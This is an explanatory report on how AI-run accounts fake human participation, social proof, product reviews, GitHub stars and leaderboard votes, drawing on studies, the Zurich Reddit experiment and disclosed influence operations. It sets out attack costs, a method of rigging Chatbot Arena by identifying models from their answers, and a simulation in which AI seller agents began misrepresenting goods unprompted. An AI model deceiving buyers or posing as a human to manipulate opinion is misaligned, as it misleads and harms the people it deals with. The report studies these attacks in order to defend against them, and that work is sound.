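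In a more direct test, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they chose it 73 per cent of the time. Instructions matter a great deal. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that in a related experiment with one partner at a time, people judged the older GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of games when it had the best instructions, against 66 per cent for real people.

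People still seem to struggle to spot AI accounts after days of contact on a social network. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people and AI accounts discussed politics on a private server in four-day rounds, and participants misidentified accounts 58 per cent of the time. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a mock network where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots trained to spread a view without getting caught. The 86 active participants scored about 0.45 at spotting them, on a scale where 1 means catching every bot and accusing no one else. Combining their reports with detection software worked better than either alone.

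People also do poorly at recognising AI writing when they judge isolated texts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) collected 856 judgments and found that people recognised 67 per cent of human-written posts but only 43 per cent of AI-altered ones, because they tended to assume a human author. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human writing, even when the news came from a small model that anyone can download.

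In some studies, people were better at telling AI from humans. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 participants correctly identified the human-written group discussion in 61 per cent of 1,205 judgments. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports 72 per cent accuracy in group chats, where the AI agents wrote much longer messages than people did. An operator could probably remove that clue by asking the agents for shorter messages.

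Even 72 per cent accuracy would be a poor basis for policing a forum. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are AI-run and that users judge both kinds correctly 72 per cent of the time. They would flag 72 of the AI accounts and 252 of the 900 people, so more than three quarters of the accounts they flagged would belong to people.

### Why a signal fades once it is cheap to fake

A long posting history used to be evidence that an account belonged to a real person, because few operators of fake accounts would pay for one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often real accounts have such a history than fake ones do. Suppose half the accounts on a site are fake, and 80 per cent of real accounts and 5 per cent of fake ones have a long, fluent history. The probability that an account with such a history is real is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94 per cent. If AI lets 80 per cent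 of the fake accounts have one too, the probability falls to 50 per cent, which is the share of all accounts that are real, so the history no longer helps to identify them.

The owners of the real accounts in this example put in as much effort as before, but that effort no longer distinguishes them from fake accounts. Nor does writing a carefully argued comment or a quick reply that fits the conversation. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* similarly describes CAPTCHAs and phone numbers as sources of friction from which platforms inferred that a human was present.

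Platforms can still learn something from behaviour that their users miss. Yan and colleagues found that software could distinguish their AI agents from people with high accuracy, using cues in the conversation that participants overlooked. Participants relied on speed, fluency and whether a teammate sounded scripted, which were only weakly related to whether the teammate was an AI. It is uncertain how long such detection will work, since operators can adjust their accounts to whatever the software looks for.

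### What still costs money

The table compares the main costs of a false participant.

| Part | With human labour | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | From under ten cents to about $5 per code, or $3 a month for a number from a trusted US carrier | The same |
| Passing a CAPTCHA | 0.1 to 0.3 cents | Nothing with free models, where they work |
| Keeping up a history | Wages for regular posting, plus months of waiting | The cost of the text, plus the same months |
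| Writing a comment | About 22 cents | About 0.15 cents |

DiResta warns of a world in which "one human can field a thousand convincing agents". Phone verification alone for a thousand accounts would cost about $260 at the average US price per code, or $3,000 a month if each account needed its own number from an ordinary carrier. A hobbyist could afford the first sum, and a small business the second. AI therefore doesn't remove every barrier to fake participation, but the remaining barrier is very low on platforms that accept cheap codes.

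Whether accounts are now the main expense depends on which phone numbers the platform accepts. Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts for six months, each writing three comments a day, for a total of 54,000 comments. Human writers would cost about $11,900 and AI about $81. If the platform requires numbers that cost $3 per account per month, the numbers cost $1,800. Replacing human writers with AI then raises the numbers' share of the bill from 13 to 96 per cent, while the total falls by a factor of seven. If the platform accepts 26-cent codes, the accounts cost only $26, less than the AI writing. Such a platform had relied, perhaps unknowingly, on the price of labour for protection.

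These sums leave out other costs. Some platforms block a network address after a failed registration, so an operator needs a supply of addresses. The better verification services need large banks of phones, and payment details cost money on sites that require them. The Cambridge index covers only phone codes, so it doesn't measure how much these items add.

AI also can't undo an operator's losses when accounts are deleted. If Community Notes removed the hundred accounts, the operator would have to obtain new phone numbers and wait another six months before the replacements could rate anything.

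## Can AI-run accounts make a minority view look like a majority view?

An operator with enough accounts can outvote a forum's real members directly, but Schroeder and colleagues worry more that fake agreement will sway the members themselves through social proof. Their article, which *Science* published in January 2026 under 22 names, rests on four premises:

- Operators can now build swarms that pass for independent people.
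- A swarm can make one view look common in many communities at once.
- People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think.
- A crowd's judgment is reliable only if its members judge independently.

### What makes a swarm different from a botnet

A botnet in the older sense is a set of accounts that repeat a message on a schedule until a platform's ranking algorithm promotes it. The accounts behave alike, so detection software can look for similarities that would be very unlikely among unconnected people.

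Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate, adapt, vary their tone and content, need very little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

The article lists five advances behind this. One operator could run thousands of personas, which would respond to local events and occasionally synchronise with a central program. Agents can map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and tailor it to them. Varied photos, slang and posting times help accounts evade detectors that look for copied behaviour. Swarms may run millions of small tests on the wording of a message and spread whatever works. Agents can run continuously, so they can stay in a community for months and gradually shift its conversation.

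### Why apparent agreement is persuasive

A swarm of AI-run accounts could plant the same claim in communities that usually disagree, then add likes to the posts that repeat it. Someone who then sees the claim on both the left and the right has good reason to take it seriously.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees ten strangers endorse it and nobody object. If the strangers judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the claim is 98 per cent likely to be true. If one operator runs all ten accounts and would endorse the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The two cases look the same to the reader, so even a careful one will be misled.

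Independence also matters when a site averages people's judgments. Averages can beat experts because individual errors cancel out. If 1,000 people make independent errors, the variance of their average is a thousandth of one person's. If reading the same posts gives their errors a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls only to about a tenth, as if the site had asked ten independent people. A swarm can therefore make the average less accurate by writing posts that many people read, even if it never votes.

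Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They treat several developments as documented:

- Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings.
- Deepfakes, which are AI-made fake images, audio or video, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
- The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

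The article describes the routes from swarms to political harm, including synthetic consensus, as "conditional claims". According to the article, these harms are most likely on platforms that reward coordinated posting, and a move to smaller communities and verified news outlets may lessen them. The article documents the components of a swarm, but no case in which a swarm changed public opinion.

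### Experiments on following others

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants heard an AI agent argue for a position while a second agent, in the same role as the participant, listened and responded. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument than when it held out, and they became more accepting at the turn when it gave in. In the first two turns, while that agent was still resisting, participants were less receptive than the control group. This supports the premise about social proof, although the study tested the influence of one companion, not a crowd.

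*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. The researchers recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

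In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent, and by the end only 6 per cent of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most members switched in every group. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most members switched only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a simple model. Each person remembers recent partners, say the last twelve, and uses the name most of them used. If confederates are 25 per cent of a large group, the chance that at least seven of a member's last twelve partners were confederates is about 1.4 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance is about 0.07 per cent, twenty times smaller. People who switch then use the new name with others, which makes further switches more likely. Below the threshold, the few who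 switch mostly meet people who use the old name, and they switch back.

If the same threshold held on a forum with 900 active members, an operator would need 300 accounts, and phone codes for them would cost about $78 at the average US price. The operator might need fewer accounts, because the model depends on how often people encounter the minority view. Fifty accounts that each post six times as often as an ordinary member would produce the same share of posts as 300 accounts posting at the ordinary rate.

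That assumption is doubtful. The participants were paid to match their partners, and nobody has convictions about what to call a stranger's face. Someone who disagrees with a political forum loses far less by saying so. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, although their model predicts only a slightly higher threshold when people are biased towards the existing convention. Participants also saw only their own partners' choices, not a tally for the group. The experiment is good evidence that repeated encounters can change behaviour, but it did not test whether a visible majority changes beliefs.

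*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played only by AI agents. Each agent in a pair chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Groups of 24 agreed on a letter without being told to, usually within 15 rounds.

The researchers then added agents committed to a different letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2 per cent result came from a group of 48, so one committed agent was enough. Agents running on another model abandoned one of the letters even without any committed agents in the group.

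Newer models have replaced the four in this experiment, so the exact thresholds matter less than how much they varied between models. The experiment is evidence about AI agents, not people, so it bears on places such as Moltbook, where agents do the posting and an attacker may target other people's agents. Ashery and colleagues found that groups could lean towards one letter even when agents tested alone showed no preference, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal how easily a group can be tipped.

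### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before an account posted it. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply.

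| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% |
| AI, also given guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

A model made the guesses about the author from up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. The guesses added only one point, well within the margin of error.

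The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The 3 per cent covers every direct reply by ordinary users, including hasty ones, although the two best AI conditions also beat about 98 per cent of the forum's regular commenters. The team replied to 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people were more likely to delete their posts after an unconvincing reply, or after a convincing one, the measured success rates are biased. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the study had no controls for other bots or for trolls. A delta records what someone said at the time, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

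The study tested persuasion by one AI account at a time and did not fake a majority, which is its more important limit as evidence about synthetic consensus. It does support the premise that AI accounts can pass as people. According to the draft, users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and their upvotes gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

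Reddit's software did better than its users at catching the researchers' accounts. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, automated spam filters hid 21 of the 34. That fits the moderators' later list of 13 accounts still active.

The AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces the objections that the moderators published in April 2025. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the team told the moderators only after the experiment. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics commission had approved "values-based" arguments, but the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

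Outside researchers were just as critical. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", mainly because nobody had consented. The team replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

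The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks to users minimal. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, raised a different harm when she asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to cause the same loss of trust, and suggest that some operators may even welcome being exposed because it spreads confusion.

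### Influence operations since 2025

OpenAI regularly reports on covert influence campaigns that it has found using ChatGPT. In these cases, posting AI-written comments has mostly failed.

Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways* covers the February 2025 report. An operator, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia, posted by accounts that claimed to belong to people in India and the United States. The comments drew little engagement. The same operator had more success with anti-American articles in Spanish, which mainstream Latin American outlets published, at least once as sponsored content.

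In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian campaign that targeted Germany's federal election and had an X account with more than 27,000 followers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling* reports that the campaign's reach was limited. Another campaign, nicknamed "Uncle Spam" and with ties to China, posted contradictory opinions on American politics from accounts with AI-made photos of supposed veterans.

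A year later, operators were automating more of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked for code to log in and manage interactions on several platforms. But automation doesn't guarantee an audience. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting a fake Israeli think tank, an operation that "reached almost no one", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

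The two operations in the report of 8 October 2026 had far more impact. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian one 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its scale from 1 to 6. The Russian operation's 5 was the first that OpenAI had reported.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments about the war between the United States and Iran. CNA reports that some of the invented journalists had social media accounts to make them look genuine, but in at least one case the platform's transparency settings showed that the accounts were based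 in Iran.

The Russian operators tricked local people in Latin America into staffing a fake research centre. They also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how a Polish news report about one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators used AI for little of this, and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

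KJZZ reports that, by OpenAI's own comparison, campaigns that placed stories in established media reached a wider audience than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. The successful operators used the credibility of a few editors and schools and did not need many fake accounts.

This record has two weaknesses as evidence about swarms. OpenAI can only report operations that used its models and that it caught, so its reports will miss an operator who runs a downloadable model and passes for a grassroots movement. The published cases also lack most of the properties in Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. People were still prompting the model and directing the accounts, and none of the reports describes agents that adapted their strategy on their own. The cases show that cheaply produced AI comments usually attract little attention, which doesn't settle what a true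 swarm could do.

### The case against: Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter

The best evidence that fake crowds change few minds comes from a study of the most famous attempt to use them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers with the posts in their feeds.

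One per cent of users, about 15 people in the sample, accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts' posts, and 10 per cent of users accounted for 98 per cent. Schroeder and colleagues write that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, which is a slightly different claim.

In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts in their feeds, though the typical user had none. The averages for national news media and politicians were 106 and 35. Self-identified strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured its candidate.

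Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views and voting preferences before the campaign with those at the end, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in either. For the vote, they estimated a change of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. For 17 of 18 outcomes on political attitudes and perceived polarisation, they ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

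The result matches decades of research on ordinary political campaigns, which has also found very small effects, even from well-targeted messages. Anyone who expects swarms of AI-run accounts to move public opinion has to explain why they would succeed where professional campaigns with real candidates and large budgets mostly fail.

Eady and colleagues state the limits of their study. It is observational and covers only Twitter. The estimates depend heavily on the few users who saw many Russian posts, and the study can't show what would have happened if other people had seen them. It also didn't measure trust in elections. Schroeder and colleagues note that spreading distrust was one of the operation's aims, so they don't accept that it simply failed.

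### Does AI remove the limits that held back the 2016 operation?

Schroeder and colleagues reply that cost, pace and iteration limited human operators, and that AI can help overcome these limits. Their reply is strongest on persuasion. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive than human experts.

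However, the experiments provided an attentive partner for every conversation, whereas a swarm has to find attentive people itself. The table shows how the reply applies to each of the four reasons Eady and colleagues give for the operation's small influence.

| Reason in 2016 | What AI could change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A few users accounted for most exposures | Agents can approach many communities at once | Ranking algorithms and users' choices of whom to follow |
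| Other political content drowned out the posts | Writing 35 times as many posts costs little | The number of posts a person reads in a day |
| Posts mainly reached committed Republicans | Agents can look for undecided people and tailor messages to them | Undecided people may not care about politics |
| Exposure had no detectable effect | Conversation persuades better than a passing post | Most users scroll past |

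AI thus removes the limits on how many comments an operator can write, but it leaves most of the limits on how much attention they get. In the operations disclosed so far, operators could write as many comments as they liked, but few people noticed them.

Still, the 2016 operation was a poor test of synthetic consensus. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the Russian content in people's feeds, so users mostly saw a few accounts rather than an apparent crowd. Eady and colleagues also measured people's own views, their votes and where they thought the candidates stood, but not what they thought other Americans believed. According to Schroeder and colleagues, a false majority works by changing that perception.

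### What evidence would decide

An experiment could keep the messages the same and vary only how many people seem to be sending them. One group would read ten comments from one account, and another would read the same comments from ten accounts. Researchers would then ask participants what they believe and what they think most people believe, and repeat the questions some weeks later. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, both answers should shift, and shift further as the number of accounts grows. If the sceptics are right, participants may misjudge the majority view but keep their own opinions.

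Researchers have already built parts of this. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants discuss a topic with three AI agents and record their opinion and confidence after each of four rounds. The agents all oppose the participant, split two to one in the participant's favour, or start with one opponent and gradually change sides. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varies the share of AI agents in a group from 0 to 75 per cent. Its 127 participants make up only about one group of 24 per condition. That is too few to locate a tipping point, because one unusual group could shift the result.

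Sample size will be a problem for any such study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people in each group. For an effect of 0.05, they need about 6,300. Small effects matter in a close vote, but most laboratory studies would miss them.

Testing the claim about iteration takes longer. Researchers would have to spend weeks comparing a swarm that learns from people's reactions with one that posts fixed messages, on a mock network with consenting users. If the learning swarm does better, the limits on human operators in 2016 mattered. The reaction to the Zurich study has made a covert version on a real forum very hard to justify.

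Platforms could answer the question about reach without an experiment, because their logs show who saw the posts of any network of AI-run accounts they remove. If 1 per cent of users again account for most of the exposures, AI has not solved the problem that limited the Russian operation. If exposure is spread across ordinary users, the 2016 result is a much weaker guide to future operations. Outside researchers can't check this unless platforms share the data, which Schroeder and colleagues call for.

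## How are reviews, stars and leaderboards manipulated?

A shop shows the average score beside every product, so anyone who can shift that average reaches every customer who opens the page. Accounts that argue on social media, by contrast, have to compete for attention, and most of the campaigns OpenAI caught got very little.

### The standard attacks

Researchers call it ballot stuffing when people inflate their own reputation by rating their own product from accounts they control or by trading high ratings with others. Disparaging a rival is called bad-mouthing. Whitewashing is replacing a name that has a bad reputation with a new one, which Friedman and Resnick's "dues" were meant to prevent.

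A seller can catch up with a well-rated rival very cheaply by bad-mouthing it. Suppose the rival's product has 100 ratings averaging 4.5 stars. Seventeen false one-star ratings bring it below 4. The product then needs 119 more five-star ratings to get back to 4.5, because a one-star rating is 3.5 stars below that average and a five-star rating is only half a star above it. Prost also cites evidence from eBay that a seller's first negative rating causes a sharp drop in sales, and that later ones arrive much faster.

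AI helps with these attacks mainly when they need written text, because it has made writing easier far more than it has made accounts or clicks easier to get. It probably helps most with bad-mouthing, since a detailed complaint makes a one-star rating more convincing, and AI can invent a different fault for each account to report. It helps less with whitewashing, because each new name still needs a new account.

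AI also changes little for sellers who earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it, and whose ratings can all be genuine. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 per cent before they leave the site.

Designers often overlook these attacks. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, reviewed systems that score the trustworthiness of networked devices. None explicitly addressed Sybil attacks or collusion, and only a few considered whitewashing.

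### Product reviews

A false rating also affects which products get honest ratings later. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) models a shop with 50 products, where shoppers favour those with a high displayed average and then leave honest but imprecise ratings.

Under that rule, false praise tends to correct itself because it attracts buyers, whose honest ratings pull the average back down. False criticism tends to last because it drives away the buyers who would have contradicted it. If a new blender has one four-star rating and a rival adds two one-star ratings, the average drops to two and the blender may never get another buyer.

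Readers are unlikely to catch a false review from its wording. People in Loth and colleagues' experiment couldn't reliably recognise machine-written news, and a review is usually much shorter. Even software that accurately detected AI writing would not give an accurate count of fake reviews, because honest customers use AI to tidy up their reviews and paid human reviewers lie.

Some sites accept ratings only from people who bought the product. This makes each false review cost money, but it costs a seller less than a rival. Suppose a product costs $20 and the site keeps 15 per cent of each sale. A seller who buys their own product through a second account loses $3 plus postage, and can sell the same item again. A rival who wants to leave a bad review pays the full $20. The rule therefore protects better against bad-mouthing than against ballot stuffing.

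### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers share software and develop it together. Each project has a page, called a repository, which users can "star" to bookmark it or show appreciation. Programmers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. They looked for two patterns that star sellers find hard to avoid:

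- **Throwaway accounts.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The researchers counted these stars only if a repository had at least 50 of them.
- **Accounts in lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, and for each repository at least half the group does so within 30 days. Sellers leave this pattern when they reuse accounts and promise quick delivery.

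The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Some had gone to popular projects that had probably never bought any, and He and colleagues think the accounts starred those projects to look normal. They therefore kept only repositories that, in at least one month, gained more than 50 suspected stars, making up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to make up more than a tenth of all the repository's stars. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

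Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a given star is fake, so the researchers tested their method indirectly. It found 81 per cent of the repositories and 76 per cent of the accounts in a known network that used fake stars to spread malicious software. By January 2025, 90 per cent of the repositories and 57 per cent of the accounts it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5 and 4 per cent of random samples. This is good evidence about the flagged repositories as a group, but it doesn't prove that any particular project bought stars. The method would also miss a seller who delivers slowly or gives every customer a different mix of accounts.

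Suspected fake stars were less than 2 per cent of all stars in the period, but they were concentrated where they could mislead users. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had fake star campaigns, or one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month.

Most of the repositories were probably traps. They were typically named to look like pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots. About 84 per cent were active for less than ten days. One supposed blockchain application had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and contained hidden code that stole cryptocurrency. Among the repositories still online, spam and malware were the largest group, followed by AI projects.

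Few of these projects reached a wide audience. Only 78 appeared in the partial archive of GitHub's trending list that the researchers used. Another 229 were linked to published software packages, and 70 per cent of those packages had no other package depending on them.

He and colleagues tested whether fake stars attract real ones by tracking repositories month by month, controlling for differences between repositories and between months. They estimated that a repository that doubled its new real stars in one month could expect about 29 per cent more real stars the next month, while doubling its new fake stars was associated with only about 5 per cent more. The benefit of fake stars shrank in the second month, and after that a larger total of fake stars was associated with slightly fewer new real ones.

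These are correlations, and a developer who buys stars may also be bad at maintaining software, which would put users off anyway. The result is still discouraging for a start-up that hopes to "fake it until it makes it". It is less reassuring about malware, because malware that works for ten days doesn't need lasting popularity, and the study counted stars rather than victims.

These campaigns did not need AI. About 78 per cent of their accounts did almost nothing except star repositories. Another 15 per cent also uploaded code and created projects, which made them look more like programmers. AI can now generate that activity easily, so detectors that look for idle accounts will become less effective. The lockstep pattern should last longer, because it comes from delivery deadlines and reused accounts. To avoid it, a seller has to work more slowly or buy more accounts.

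### Leaderboards that rank AI models

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site then gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that voters can still pick out their favourite, because they write the question and can choose one that the models answer differently.

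Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family more than 90 per cent of the time, but the site discards votes when a model's name appears in the conversation. Huang and colleagues therefore collected 50 answers to each question from each of 22 models in advance, and trained a simple program to recognise the target model from the words it used. On a test where half the answers came from the target, the program was right more than 95 per cent of the time for most models, given the best type of question. Mathematical and non-English questions worked especially well. Using only the length of the answer also worked better than chance.

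The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only after identifying the target model.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker could move the fifth-place model, which had 47,703 votes, to first place by adding about 7 per cent more. Finding opportunities to vote takes more effort, because the site picked the target model in only about one conversation in 65. The site picks newly released models more often, which makes the attack easier when the ranking attracts the most interest.

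Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into building the detector, obtaining accounts and carrying out each conversation. Without any defences, one account is enough, and the detector costs about $440. The next table shows what individual defences would add to the cost of moving a model from second to first, using the researchers' estimate for new questions and the prices given earlier for phone codes and CAPTCHAs.

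| Defence | Added cost over 45,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA for every conversation | $45 to $135 |
| Phone-verified accounts, each limited to ten conversations | About $1,170 |
| Counting only questions that nobody has used before | About $99,000 |

The last defence is by far the strongest, because the attacker has to train a new detector for each question, which costs about $2.20. But it does little against a company that runs a model, which has the most to gain. The company can record everything its model writes and look up each answer there. It could also hide a statistical mark in the model's text that only the company can recognise.

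Sites can also look for accounts with unusual votes. An attacker who votes only for the target stands out, so they also have to vote on pairs that don't include it. The site can detect random votes on those pairs by comparing them with ordinary users' votes, but votes that follow the published ranking blend in. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking so that the site can detect anyone who copies it. Larger alterations make copying easier to detect but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

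The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024. When they published in January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast an account could act, and its operators were adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. The logins are probably more useful than reCAPTCHA, because free AI models have since passed it easily.

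### Streaming counts

Music streaming services pay artists according to how often people play their tracks, so fake plays earn money directly. The streaming service Deezer reported that up to 85 per cent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

AI contributes to this fraud by supplying the music. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, whereas 100 plays of each of 10,000 songs might not. Fraudsters need a large catalogue to spread their plays like this, and they can now generate one.

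### When AI agents read the ratings

Shoppers have begun to ask AI agents to choose products for them. In experiments so far, agents have been easier to influence than people, although they could read ratings better because they can compare every listing without getting tired.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 AI models chose between pairs of similar products in a realistic online shop. In some trials, the researchers added a line to one product's page, such as a claim that it was a best seller. Among 30 people given the same kind of choice, such lines changed the likelihood of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points, and a higher rating changed it by 5. The AI models responded several times as strongly in many cases, and some effects exceeded 90 points.

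Agents can also overlook a real difference in ratings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock shop where one of several otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 29 per cent. Both made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a claim of popularity is worth in money. They showed models two equivalent products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives that price premium for headphones.

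| Claim added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |

With the third claim, a seller could charge about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones and still win half of GPT-4o's choices against an equivalent rival. A neutral extra sentence supported a 2 per cent premium with GPT-4o, so the two weaker claims added nothing beyond that. The premium also depends on how strongly a model reacts to price, and Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacts strongly to higher prices.

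The experiment used only six pairs of headphones, and for the third claim the premium ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent between pairs. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the exact figures matter less than the method. The models had no way to check the sales claims, yet several still paid more for products that carried them. A dishonest seller can therefore influence such models without fake accounts, just by writing that 100,000 people bought the product.

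Relying on agents also makes shoppers more alike. A misleading review persuades only some people, but a trick that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the rest. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, one round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments. An update to a single model also shifted a large share of sales between products that had not changed.

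AI sellers may exploit ratings too. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents were the buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, but buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. Sellers began to misrepresent their goods without being told to cheat. They cheated less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by showing the claim was false.

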